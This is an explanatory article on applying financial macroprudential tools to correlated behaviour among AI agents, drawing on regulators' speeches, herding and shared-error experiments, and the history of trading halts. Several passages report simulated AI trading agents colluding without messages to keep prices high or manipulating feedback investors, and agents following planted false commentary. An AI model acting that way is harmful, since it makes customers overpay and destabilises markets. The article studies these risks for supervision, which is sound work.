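# Could circuit breakers, countercyclical buffers and other macroprudential tools damp correlated behaviour among AI agents?

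## What the tools are for and what it means for AI agents to act alike

Macroprudential tools are the rules and powers that financial authorities use to protect the financial system as a whole. The best known are automatic trading halts, extra capital that banks build up in good years, stress tests, and caps on how much of one asset a trader may hold. Some date back decades, but they became central to regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. Central bankers and AI researchers are now asking whether similar tools could restrain AI agents when large numbers of them do the same thing at once. These agents are programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human direction.

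### Why safe firms can add up to an unsafe system

Many financial rules protect firms individually, an approach regulators call microprudential. For instance, a supervisor checks that a bank has enough capital (what it owns minus what it owes) to survive its own likely losses. Simple arithmetic shows the weakness of this approach.

In a simple example, ten banks each hold £100 million of the same bonds and have £94 million of debt, which leaves each with £6 million of capital. Their capital must be at least 5% of their assets. If the price of the bonds falls by 2%, each bank has bonds worth £98 million and capital of £4 million, or about 4.1%, which is below the minimum. The quickest remedy is to sell bonds and repay debt. With £4 million of capital, a bank can hold at most £80 million of bonds, so it sells £18 million.

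If only one bank did this, the price would hardly move and the bank would be safe again. But all ten do it, and £180 million of bonds reach a market whose usual buyers are busy selling. Suppose the price drops by another 2%. Even ignoring losses on the bonds being sold, the £80 million of bonds each bank kept is now worth £78.4 million, and its capital is down to £2.4 million. To get back to 5%, each bank has to sell about £30 million more, which is a bigger sale than the first.

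Every bank obeyed the rule, and every sale made sense for the bank that made it. Economists call it a fallacy of composition to assume that a system of safe banks must itself be safe. After 2008 this became a standard argument for wider rules, in reports such as *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009). Macroprudential policy starts from the combined effect of banks' decisions. In Britain it is the job of the Financial Policy Committee. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes the committee's main task as identifying, monitoring and acting against risks to the system.

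Joint selling also causes problems outside banking. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the committee observed that hedge funds in many government bond markets borrow relatively heavily and follow similar strategies. Market intelligence suggested that these funds had helped push up French government borrowing costs by selling to cut their debts. Little of that stress spread to other markets, but the committee thought that in a severe episode such selling could impair markets and affect the banks that lend to the funds.

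### The four tools

A circuit breaker, or halt, pauses activity automatically when a price or some other measure crosses a stated threshold. The pause gives people time to find out what is going on and gives buyers time to come back. A kill switch is a different thing: it stops one system or one firm outright, usually because a person has decided to use it. (AI researchers also use "circuit breaker" for a method of training models, which has nothing to do with trading halts.)

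The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks must build up during credit booms and may use in times of stress, once the authority releases it. If the ten banks had held a buffer of 2.5% on top of their £6 million, each would have had £6.5 million left after the first fall in price, or 6.6% of its assets. That is above the basic 5%, so no bank would have to sell, provided the authority let them use the buffer instead of requiring the full 7.5%.

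A stress test checks how a firm or a whole system would fare under a severe but plausible scenario. The authority writes the scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and the authority or the banks work out the losses.

Position limits cap how much of one contract or asset a trader may hold, so that one trader's exit does less damage. Large-exposure limits similarly cap how much a bank could lose if a single counterparty failed.

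### From banks to AI agents

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked in *Agents of change* (2026) whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. In the speech, given at the European Central Bank's Sintra forum on 30 June, she suggested that simulations of trading agents, such as the Bank's joint Project Logos, could explore the idea, but she did not propose a rule. She also argued that the question used to be whether firms can use models well, and now includes whether the system can observe and contain what the models do, which moves it from microprudential to macroprudential thinking. By November the committee was writing in the Bank of England report that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control single agents and keep them to their intended goals, and to manage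 the interactions among many. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee accepted that harm could arise even when each system works as intended, as it did with the ten banks. It also judged that agents still play a limited part in the functions on which the financial system depends, and it wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority.

Systems can be agents to different degrees. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024), a working paper of the Bank for International Settlements, describes AI agents as systems that add planning, long-term memory and, typically, tools to a large language model. The tools let them run code, use the internet or place trades. Autonomous programs have traded at high speed for years, but the newer agents, unlike those programs, can analyse data, write code and revise their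 own plans.

Firms vary in how much freedom they give AI agents. In a Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority survey released in October 2026 and reported by Business Quarter, 80% of full-survey respondents used agents to support decisions that stayed under human control. The survey also found that 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had systems with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. When an agent only makes recommendations, a person can hesitate before acting, but many people who read the same recommendation may still act alike.

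A fleet here means many AI agents acting at the same time, under one operator or several, often on the same underlying model. A bank's customer-service agents are a fleet. So are the shopping assistants of a million unrelated households if they are all working at the same time, though no single operator sees all of them.

Correlated behaviour means that agents take similar actions at the same time more often than independent agents would. Some overlap happens by chance. Suppose each of 1,000 trading agents has a 1% chance of selling in any given minute. On average ten of them sell, and if they decide independently the number rarely strays far from ten; its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 3. For *n* agents that each act with probability *p*, where any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the number acting (the square of the standard deviation) is

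*n p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1) *ρ*].

With a correlation of only 0.05, the standard deviation rises from about 3 to about 22. The average is still ten and each agent still sells in 1% of minutes, so a supervisor who tested any one agent alone would find nothing different about it. But bursts of fifty or more sellers, which independent agents would practically never produce, become likely enough to plan for. The term (*n* − 1) *ρ* also grows with the number of agents, so a correlation too weak to matter among ten agents can account for most of the variance among a million.

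### Where the correlation comes from

Agents can end up acting alike for four reasons, and a tool that helps with one of them may be useless against another.

A common shock is one event, such as a faulty update or a false news item, that reaches many agents at once. The clearest example involves neither finance nor AI. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update, and Windows computers at airlines, hospitals and many other organisations crashed within hours. Breeden cited the episode as a case where patching itself disrupted operations. The computers failed together because they ran the same software and received the same file, not because they were reacting to one another. A fleet of agents that depends on one model would be exposed in the same way if the model's provider released a bad version.

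Herding means setting aside one's own information to follow what others do. Feedback means that agents' actions change the prices or conditions that other agents then react to. People often confuse the two, and the stock market crash of 19 October 1987, when the main US share index lost more than a fifth of its value in a day, illustrates the difference. Some large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that computer programs helped to carry out. When share prices fell, these investors sold futures contracts on the market index to cap their losses. The selling pushed prices lower, which led to more selling. Aldasoro and colleagues associate the early trading programs with both cascades and herding in that crash. Under the definitions above, the programs' contribution looks mostly like feedback, because they responded to the price and had no private information to set aside.

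In strategic coordination, agents choose their actions based on how they expect the others to respond, and so reach a joint result that benefits them. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, raised this possibility in November 2026. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall thought autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (the readiness of traders to buy and sell). Agents can collude without exchanging messages. Two agents that keep meeting in the same market may each learn that undercutting the other brings retaliation, and both may settle on a high price.

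In practice, several sources of correlated behaviour can occur together. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could speed up deposit runs, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Suppose a false report that a bank is failing reaches ten thousand agents that manage household savings. Many believe it and move the money, so the report acts as a common shock. Another agent judges the report to be false but moves its customer's money anyway because it sees deposits leaving, which is herding. The withdrawals then force the bank to sell bonds at a loss, and agents that had stayed put react to its worsening accounts. This is feedback, and it can continue even if no agent still believes the original report. Strategic coordination would require something more, such as agents threatening to leave together to get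 a better interest rate.

Barr also pointed to traders who rely on a small group of models with overlapping training data. This is model monoculture, the dependence of many agents on one model or on models that make similar mistakes. It is best treated as a condition that strengthens the other sources, not as a separate source. If every savings agent runs on the same model, the false report will tend to fool all of them or none, but how alike agents really are has to be measured.

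### What "damp" can mean

Damping correlated behaviour could mean making the agents less alike, slowing the feedback between them, reducing what is at stake when they act, or absorbing the loss afterwards. Suppose a fleet of agents, all running on one model, maintains computers at several hundred hospitals, and the model starts to misread a routine warning and shut servers down.

If the hospitals had used agents built on different models, fewer would have made the error at the same moment. If each shutdown also moves work to servers elsewhere, which then issue warnings of their own, a pause on further shutdowns would slow that chain. A cap on how many servers one agent may switch off would leave the agents just as alike and just as fast, but each mistake would do less damage. Spare servers would let the hospitals carry on while staff repaired the damage. Breeden raised the possibility of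 similar back-up measures for banks, including completely separate back-up systems and arrangements for one institution to take over another's basic functions, as in the "Power Banking" programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. Spare capacity can make up for lost computing time, but it can't undo the harm if a patient dies while the servers are down.

The financial tools divide up as follows.

| Tool | What it aims to do | How |
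|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Slow the feedback | Stops the next round of actions until people or systems can check the last one |
| Countercyclical capital buffer | Absorb the loss | Sets resources aside in calm times for use in stress |
| Position limit, large-exposure limit | Shrink what is at stake | Caps what one participant can hold, or lose to one counterparty |
| Stress test | None of the four | Reveals weaknesses, which someone then has to fix by other means |

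Some tools have a second effect. In the bank example, the buffer absorbed a loss, so no bank had to sell, and this also weakened the feedback. A stress test may lead an authority to demand more capital or a lower limit, but the capital or the limit then provides the damping.

None of these tools, in its usual financial form, is meant to make participants less alike. A limit would come closest if an authority used it to cap the share of agents that may depend on one model, instead of the amount that one trader may hold. The tools are also poorly suited to strategic coordination. Agents that quietly keep prices high cause no sudden fall that would trigger a halt, and the customers who bear the losses have no buffer.

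## Measuring whether agents act alike, and why

One number gives a first idea of how alike the agents in a fleet are: the average correlation between pairs of them. Suppose a fleet has *N* agents, each agent's action (say, the amount it buys or sells) has variance *s*², and any two agents' actions have correlation *r*. The variance of their average action is then

*s*² [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*].

This is the earlier formula for the number of sellers, restated for an average. As the fleet grows, the second term shrinks because the agents' separate quirks cancel out, but the first term does not change.

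If 10,000 agents have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, the variance of their average action is about 0.2 times that of a single agent's action, compared with 0.0001 times if they were independent. Correlation therefore makes the variance about 2,000 times as large, and the average action swings about 45 times as much. An average over just five independent agents would swing by the same amount, so the fleet's effective number of agents is about five. In general, the effective number for *N* agents with correlation *r* is *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*], which never exceeds 1/*r*. Adding another 90,000 agents of the same kind would still leave it at about five.

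A fleet of 10,000 agents has almost 50 million pairs, so comparing every pair is laborious. It is quicker to divide the variance of the fleet's average action over time by the variance of a typical agent's action. In a large fleet, the result is very close to *r*.

### A risk that a bigger fleet does not dilute

A supervisor cannot see from an average correlation when the agents move together. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) split the harm from each agent into a part caused by a common shock, which hits every agent on a shared model at once, and a part that is private to that agent and independent of the rest. They measure the fleet's risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. The monograph gives their own views, not those of their employer, the Federal Reserve.

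Suppose the common shock hits on 1% of days and costs each agent £100, while the agents' private gains and losses average zero. The average loss over all days is then £1 per agent. Expected shortfall here is the average loss over the worst 5% of days. A very large fleet loses £100 per agent on a fifth of those days and almost nothing on the rest, so its expected shortfall is about £20 per agent. Without the common shock, expected shortfall would fall towards zero as the fleet grew, but the shock keeps it from falling below £20 however large the fleet is. More generally, a shock that costs each agent *M* and has probability *p* sets a floor of *Mp*/(1 − *τ*), where 1 − *τ* is the share of worst cases (here 5%) and *p* is no larger than that share.

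If the private gains and losses in this example have a standard deviation of about £20, the correlation between agents over all days is 0.2, the same as in the fleet of 10,000 above. But on the 99% of days without a shock, the correlation is zero. There is a slightly better than even chance that three months of trading will include no shock, and a supervisor who measured *r* over a quarter without one would conclude that the agents were independent.

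These figures are invented for the example. Nagaraj and Lee's parameters are also illustrative, and they name calibration to real deployments as the main open problem. Their theorem assumes that agents on one model share a shock and derives the consequences. Only measurement can establish how large that shock is or how often it occurs.

The monograph also covers agents that respond to one another. If each agent passes on a fraction *λ* of its peers' average harm, the fleet's average harm grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *λ*), so a fraction of one half doubles it. Nagaraj and Lee note that in a large fleet with no common shock, the private shocks cancel before the multiplier applies, so the average harm is higher but no less predictable. The danger returns if agents defer to their peers more under stress. For example, if *λ* is 0.2 in calm times and 0.8 in a crisis, the multiplier rises from 1.25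 to 5, and harm quadruples across the whole fleet even if no two agents share a model. So it makes sense to measure calm and stressed periods separately.

### Whether AI agents follow the crowd

Most of the evidence on how AI traders behave together comes from simulations, because few of them trade on their own yet. St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that human traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while.

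The most careful test of herding among AI agents so far repeats an experiment done with people. In 2009 the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had 32 finance professionals trade a single asset whose final value would be either 0 or 100. Each trader got a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see what earlier traders had done. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, replaced the professionals with AI agents. Lee is also a co-author of the monograph. They averaged the results across four language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro). Each version of the experiment had four sessions of eight trading rounds.

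In one version the price already reflected everything that earlier trades revealed, so traders always did best to follow their private signal. The AI agents followed it fully in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the other version the price adjusted too slowly, and copying earlier traders could sometimes be profitable. The AI agents followed their signals 97% of the time, against 51% for the professionals. In slides also titled *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, presented at a Bank of Finland conference, Hansen and Lee (2026) report herding in about 6% of the professionals' decisions in this version and in none of the AI agents'.

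The agents avoided herding partly because they reasoned badly, which makes this result less reassuring. In one round, the price stood at 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 if its signal was good and 30 if it was bad, based only on the signal's 70% accuracy. With the earlier trades taken into account, the correct values were 96 and 83, both above the price, so buying was the better choice either way. Herding would have been the most profitable action in 37% of the AI agents' decisions, but they never chose it.

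Hansen and Lee then gave the agents extra guidance on how to maximise profit, as a proxy for the tuning a financial firm would probably do. Herding rose from zero to 47% of decisions, and the average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the experiment's currency. So a firm that doesn't tune its agents gives up most of the available profit. If real markets are similar, competition will push firms towards agents that herd.

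The four models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may well make better use of the trading history without coaching, which would make them better traders and more likely to follow others.

One variation on the experiment turned up a different problem. The original signals had neutral colours, white for good and blue for bad. When Hansen and Lee used green for good and red for bad, the agents followed their signals 99% of the time. When they reversed the colours, that fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the agents did the exact opposite of what their signals implied. Those reversed trades can't have been copying, because they changed with the signal. The models seem to have picked up the same association between red and bad news. (Some copying did appear as well: about 9% of decisions followed the crowd.)

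### When the same information misleads everyone

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied shared mistakes of this sort in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They showed seven language models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, along with recent trends, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its answers. They then subtracted the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained. This step matters because agents that all buy an underpriced asset are correlated but also useful. Finally, they measured how closely the remaining trading, which the gap did not justify, matched across the 21 possible pairs of models.

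Pairs of more capable models matched more closely. The researchers' regressions explained 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on which general benchmark they used to measure capability. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Across the panel, averaging over ever more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half the single-model variance of 0.021. By the formula above, this implies a correlation of nearly 0.5 and an effective number of about two.

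That number may not apply directly to a real fleet. The twenty-one pairs provide less evidence than their count suggests, because each of the seven models appears in six of them. Averaging five answers also removes some of the randomness that would make individual agents differ. As Ross and colleagues acknowledge, the leftover behaviour is not all error. Two models that both react sensibly to a change in analysts' views will also look correlated.

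The researchers next built a simulated market to test how such agents affect prices. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Noise traders, who buy and sell at random, shared the market with AI agents running on one of three models. The price followed the true value more closely as the share of AI agents rose, because in this market the agents agreed with one another and were right about the value. When all the traders were AI agents, the average error was 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models that traded harder against mispricing produced smaller errors.

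The researchers then gave every agent eight pieces of commentary in each round, all containing the false claim that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only AI agents, the pricing error rose to five to seven times that of random traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral commentary to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

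The test was harsh because all the commentary pointed the same way, reached every agent and told them to trade on the lower value. The experiment therefore measured obedience as well as judgement. The researchers also ran each condition only three times. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models and the most often wrong, but three models are too few to establish that capability makes the damage worse. For a supervisor, the most important finding is that the same tendency to agree can steady a market or destabilise it, depending on whether the shared information is true. A high *r* is therefore a reason to check how often the agents are right when they move together.

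Researchers have found shared errors outside finance too. Ross and colleagues cite work by Elliot Kim and others, who compared more than 350 language models and found that they agreed on roughly 60% of incorrect answers. Kim's group attributed much of this agreement to shared architectures. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that coming from the same company makes no difference, although two companies can use very similar architectures. Shashwat Goel and others found that agreement rises with capability, and argued that this undermines the use of AI to oversee AI. If one agent writes a hospital's software and another reviews it, the reviewer is more likely to miss the bugs that the writer missed.

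Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed, in a theoretical result that Ross and colleagues also cite, that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, everyone can end up worse off even if it is more accurate than what each of them used before. For example, if every employer screens applicants in its own way, a good candidate whom one employer wrongly rejects may still get a job elsewhere, but if they all use the same algorithm, they will all reject that candidate.

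These studies measured one-off decisions, in which no agent's choice changed the conditions other agents faced next. They are evidence that agents make the same errors, but they do not show how far an error would spread.

### Guessing what the others will do

In a run on a bank or a fund, an agent's best action depends on what it expects other agents to do. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, tested this with a simple mutual fund in which each investor decides whether to take money out early. The more investors leave, the worse it is to stay. In theory, everyone should leave when the fund's investments are weak and stay when they are strong. When the investments are between these extremes, either outcome can sustain itself.

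The researchers compared language models with Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error and keep a running score for each action. Both kinds of agent behaved as theory predicts at the extremes. In the middle range, the Q-learning agents settled on a sharp common threshold for withdrawing. The language models made different predictions about what the others would do, even when given identical prompts, and only some of them withdrew.

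When the researchers added a risk that the fund's investment would default, the Q-learning agents began to leave even when staying was better for them. After a few bad outcomes they rarely stayed, so they rarely learned that staying was usually profitable. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect. The language models, which calculated expected returns, hardly changed their behaviour.

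Identical prompts did not produce identical behaviour, so supervisors cannot measure how alike agents act by counting how many run on one model. They also cannot assume that giving agents different information will make them act differently. When each language model received a slightly different private signal about the fund, the agents became more consistent, because the signals helped them form similar expectations of one another.

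Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied feedback directly. They recreated a laboratory market in which six participants forecast an asset's price over 50 periods and earned more for accurate forecasts. The forecasts also set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3)/1.05.

If all six agents forecast the asset's fundamental value of 60, the price is 60. If all six forecast 200, the price is about 193, so an optimistic forecast is largely self-fulfilling. The agents could not see one another's forecasts and did not know how many others there were. They influenced one another only through the price.

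The researchers tried 15 language models, from small open ones to o3, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash. Some of the most advanced models settled on the fundamental value. Others produced bubbles much like those in the original experiment with people. (A bubble here meant a price above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row.)

Mixing models did not reliably calm the market. Identical mixed markets were sometimes stable and sometimes produced repeated bubbles, even when only a minority of the agents ran on models that formed bubbles on their own. A supervisor would therefore learn very little from a single simulation with a stable price. Advanced models that valued the asset sensibly among their own kind began to follow trends when other agents did, which could raise their earnings but also make the market more volatile.

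### Why the experiments disagree

These experiments appear to contradict one another mostly because their designs let the agents share different things. Hansen and Lee's agents rarely followed the crowd, Ross and colleagues' agents made the same mistakes, Anand and colleagues' language models chose different actions, and Saxena and colleagues' agents sometimes chased trends.

Hansen and Lee gave every trader a separate signal, so, apart from the trouble with colours, their agents could only go wrong together by ignoring those signals and copying. Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same commentary, so the agents could go wrong together without copying anyone. Herding and shared error are different, and a low score for one is no evidence about the other. An agent that ignores the crowd may even be more exposed to shared error, because it also ignores signs that other traders have better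 information.

The word "herding" adds to the confusion. Hansen and Lee note that they define it more narrowly than wider discussions of AI and finance do, where it often covers any rise in correlation. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank's simulations would focus on "herding". By November, according to Business Quarter, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was looking at agents that respond to similar information, which is closer to the experiment by Ross and colleagues. A test that checked only for copying would pass a group of agents that all believed the same false news story.

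### Agents that coordinate for profit

Strategic coordination needs to be tested for separately, because agents that collude may look quite different from agents that panic. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated trading programs that learn by trial and error. According to Hansen and Lee, the programs coordinated their trades and earned more than they could have under competition. Anand and colleagues cite similar results for prices in ordinary markets, first with Q-learning programs and later with language models.

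Collusion may not require much intelligence. Anand and colleagues compare their over-cautious Q-learning agents to another of Dou's findings, which they call "algorithmic stupidity". This is when programs settle on a strategy that is not optimal by the standards of game theory, simply because of how they learn. An investigator who searched the agents' reasoning for a plan to collude might therefore find nothing, even though customers were paying too much.

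Newer work by Dou and Goldstein connects collusion to feedback trading. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. A few agents could start a price movement that other investors would then extend. A trading halt might stop the swing without addressing the coordination that caused it.

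Jonathan Hall warned about collusion in November 2026, as Jakubowski reported, and had already done so in a speech, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). The speech set out two ways AI models could threaten financial stability, which Financial Institutions News's *BoE looks at AI and financial stability* summarised as a brittle, highly correlated market and trading agents whose incentives conflict with the public good. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall also warned that agents might collude in ways that escape detection, and said that heads of trading would be responsible if something went wrong. However, the evidence that agents actually collude still comes from simulations.

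### Finding the cause

To diagnose a burst of joint activity, someone needs records that most operators would have to plan for in advance. For each decision, a useful log holds:

- the exact time, the action and its size, including decisions to do nothing;
- the model, its version and its instructions;
- what the agent read beforehand, including prices and other agents' messages;
- how close the agent was to any limit, such as running out of cash.

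Decisions to do nothing are easy to leave out, but without them nobody can tell whether fifty sellers came from a fleet of sixty or sixty thousand. The limits matter because, in a simulation by Ross and colleagues, much of the similarity between agents on different models came from their identical starting portfolios, which made them run out of cash or stock at about the same time.

With these records, an analyst can calculate *r* after subtracting the actions that the facts justified, and then compare pairs of agents. Suppose pairs on the same model have a correlation of 0.5, and pairs on different models 0.2. In the breakdown that Ross and colleagues use, 0.2 of the variance then comes from a common environment, such as the same news or similar portfolios, and 0.3 comes from the model. Spreading the fleet over many models would raise its effective number from two to five at best. Even that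 may be optimistic, because the breakdown assumes that different model families have unrelated quirks. If companies train their models on similar data, the models may share faults that changes in the news or in the agents' portfolios would not remove.

Timing helps to tell a common shock from feedback. After a common shock, agents tend to act soon after they receive the same input, whatever the other agents have done. Feedback comes in waves, each following a change in prices or conditions that the previous wave caused. Estimating how many further agents each action sets off also helps. If the average is below one, a halt adds little because the cascade would end by itself. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of a fault that spreads from agent to agent, a faulty agent that passes its output to four others, each with a 20% chance of failing as a result, causes 0.8 further failures on average, and the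 fault dies out. If the chance is 50%, it causes two further failures on average, and a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the fleet.

Logs alone are often not enough to tell whether agents influenced one another or share a weakness, because both can leave nearly the same record. Economists know this problem from studies of peer effects among people, and Nagaraj and Lee expect supervisors to run into it. The way around it is to run an experiment that replays the episode with copies of the agents and changes what the copies can see.

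Suppose we replay the case of the 10,000 savings agents that received a false report about a bank. When the agents see neither the report nor other customers' withdrawals, 100 of them move their money. With only the report, 6,000 do. With only the withdrawals, 500 do, and with both, 9,000. The report is the main cause, but 3,000 agents move their money only when they also see withdrawals. A pause after the first wave might hold those 3,000 back. It would come too late for the other 6,000 unless it stopped their transfers before the money left and gave someone time to correct the report.

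A further replay can separate herding from feedback by hiding the withdrawals and showing the agents only the bank's worsening accounts. Agents that still leave are part of a feedback loop, while those that leave only when they can see other customers go are herding. Each replay needs many runs because language models give varying answers to the same prompt. A replay of a past episode is narrower than a stress test, which examines how the fleet would handle events that have not happened yet.

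Testing for collusion requires a different experiment, in which the analyst makes one agent in the simulated market cut its price and watches how the others respond. In a competitive market, they may match the cut, and prices stay low. If they punish the agent for a while and prices then return to their old high level, the agents have probably learned to coordinate. An agent can also learn to charge too much without any threat of punishment, so the analyst should also compare prices with the competitive level.

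The findings point to different tools:

| Finding | Likely source | What to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Agents act soon after one input, even when a replay hides what others did | Common shock | Reserves to absorb the loss; a halt if it can stop actions before they take effect |
| Pairs on the same model agree far more than other pairs | Model monoculture | A limit on dependence on one model |
| Pairs on different models agree almost as much | Shared information, similar positions or similar training | Reserves and position limits; adding models would help little |
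| Actions come in waves, and holding prices fixed in a replay ends them | Feedback | A halt or position limits |
| Agents abandon their own evidence when they see others act | Herding | A halt, or changes to what agents can see of one another |
| Agents look independent, but all the data come from calm periods | Unknown | A stress test |
| Prices stay above the competitive level, and a price cut brings retaliation | Strategic coordination | Competition enforcement, since none of the four tools targets it |

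## What trading halts have done in markets

Trading halts are the tool aimed most directly at feedback, and exchanges have used them long enough to leave a detailed record. US exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988 in response to the October 1987 crash. By 2016, more than 30 countries had some kind of halt or price limit. The success of halts has depended on their design and on why prices were falling.

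### How a halt works

The US market-wide circuit breaker stops trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. A computer system checks the index every second. A fall of 7% (Level 1) or 13% (Level 2) stops trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% (Level 3) stops it for the rest of the day. Levels 1 and 2 can each apply only once a day, and neither applies in the last 35 minutes before the 4 pm close. The exchanges explain these rules in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which they wrote with advisers from six investment and trading firms.

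Individual stocks have a separate mechanism, known as limit up-limit down. It prevents trades outside a price band, typically 5% either side of the stock's average price over the last five minutes. If one side of the market moves outside the band, the stock enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. According to Moise (2023), the limit state is meant to stop a momentary gap in liquidity from causing a large price change. If the gap lasts the full 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes so that the price can adjust to whatever has changed.

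Traders can still place and cancel orders during such a pause, but no order executes. The pause ends with a reopening auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. Suppose a seller wants to sell 300 shares at once, and the only buyers want 100 at £10, 100 at £9 and 100 at £8. In continuous trading, the sale drives the price down to £8. If a pause gives another buyer time to offer £9.80 for 200 shares, all 300 can sell at £9.80 in the auction.

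CME, the Chicago exchange that trades S&P 500 futures, has the shortest halt, a pause of a few seconds called "stop logic". It interrupts chains of automatic selling. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

A halt gives buyers and news time to arrive and lets firms check whether a strange order was a mistake. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that it also gives brokers time to contact clients for new instructions or more margin (the cash that backs a trade). The Brady Report, the official inquiry into the 1987 crash, argued that a market under enough strain will stop anyway as systems jam and buyers disappear, so it is better to plan the stop in advance.

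A halt may also prevent a market run. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some market crashes to bank runs.

### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, between 2:32 and 2:45 pm, the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies dropped about 9%, then rebounded within minutes. The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading, because its lowest threshold was then a 10% fall. That threshold also stopped applying at 2:30 pm, so even a slightly larger fall would not have triggered it.

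Much of the early selling was in E-minis, which are futures on the S&P 500. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, which summarises the official findings, one fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in those 13 minutes. Investors selling for longer-term reasons sold about 80,000 contracts in total, while those buying for longer-term reasons bought only about 50,000. Short-term traders absorbed the remaining 30,000.

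At 2:45:28 CME's stop logic paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers then came back, and the price stabilised and began to rise. The algorithm that had started the trouble kept selling until 2:51, so the pause seems to have worked by breaking the chain of reactions among everyone else. The recovery was incomplete. According to FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee*, the gap between the best buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before.

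The pause covered only futures, and a second shortage of buyers hit individual shares at about the same time. About 14% of securities fell at least 10% below their 2:40 price, and a few traded at one cent. In response, regulators introduced pauses for single stocks, starting that June.

Prices might have stopped falling without the five-second pause, but the timing makes this the best single case for a very short halt. A regulators' advisory committee agreed that the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

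### Missing prices in August 2015

The new single-stock pauses were tested most severely on the morning of 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 pauses that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are funds that hold a basket of shares and trade like a share.

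Dealers normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket. If the fund becomes cheaper than the shares in it, they buy the fund and sell the shares. But nearly half of the funds' securities did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because other safeguards delayed them. Without those prices, dealers could not tell what a fund was worth or easily hedge a purchase. Some funds traded at sharp discounts to the value of their assets, as the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) said in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs*.

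A safeguard in one part of the market had therefore removed information that traders in another part needed, but this was only part of the explanation. The price of a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung wildly, even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time. In addition, 80% of exchange-traded products never paused.

### China's breaker lasts four days

China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year for its shares. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that the index fell by 5% on 4 January, the breaker's first day, and trading stopped. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January both thresholds tripped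 again, and the session lasted 30 minutes, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt, anyone who might need to sell that day knew that a small further fall would prevent them from selling until the next morning.

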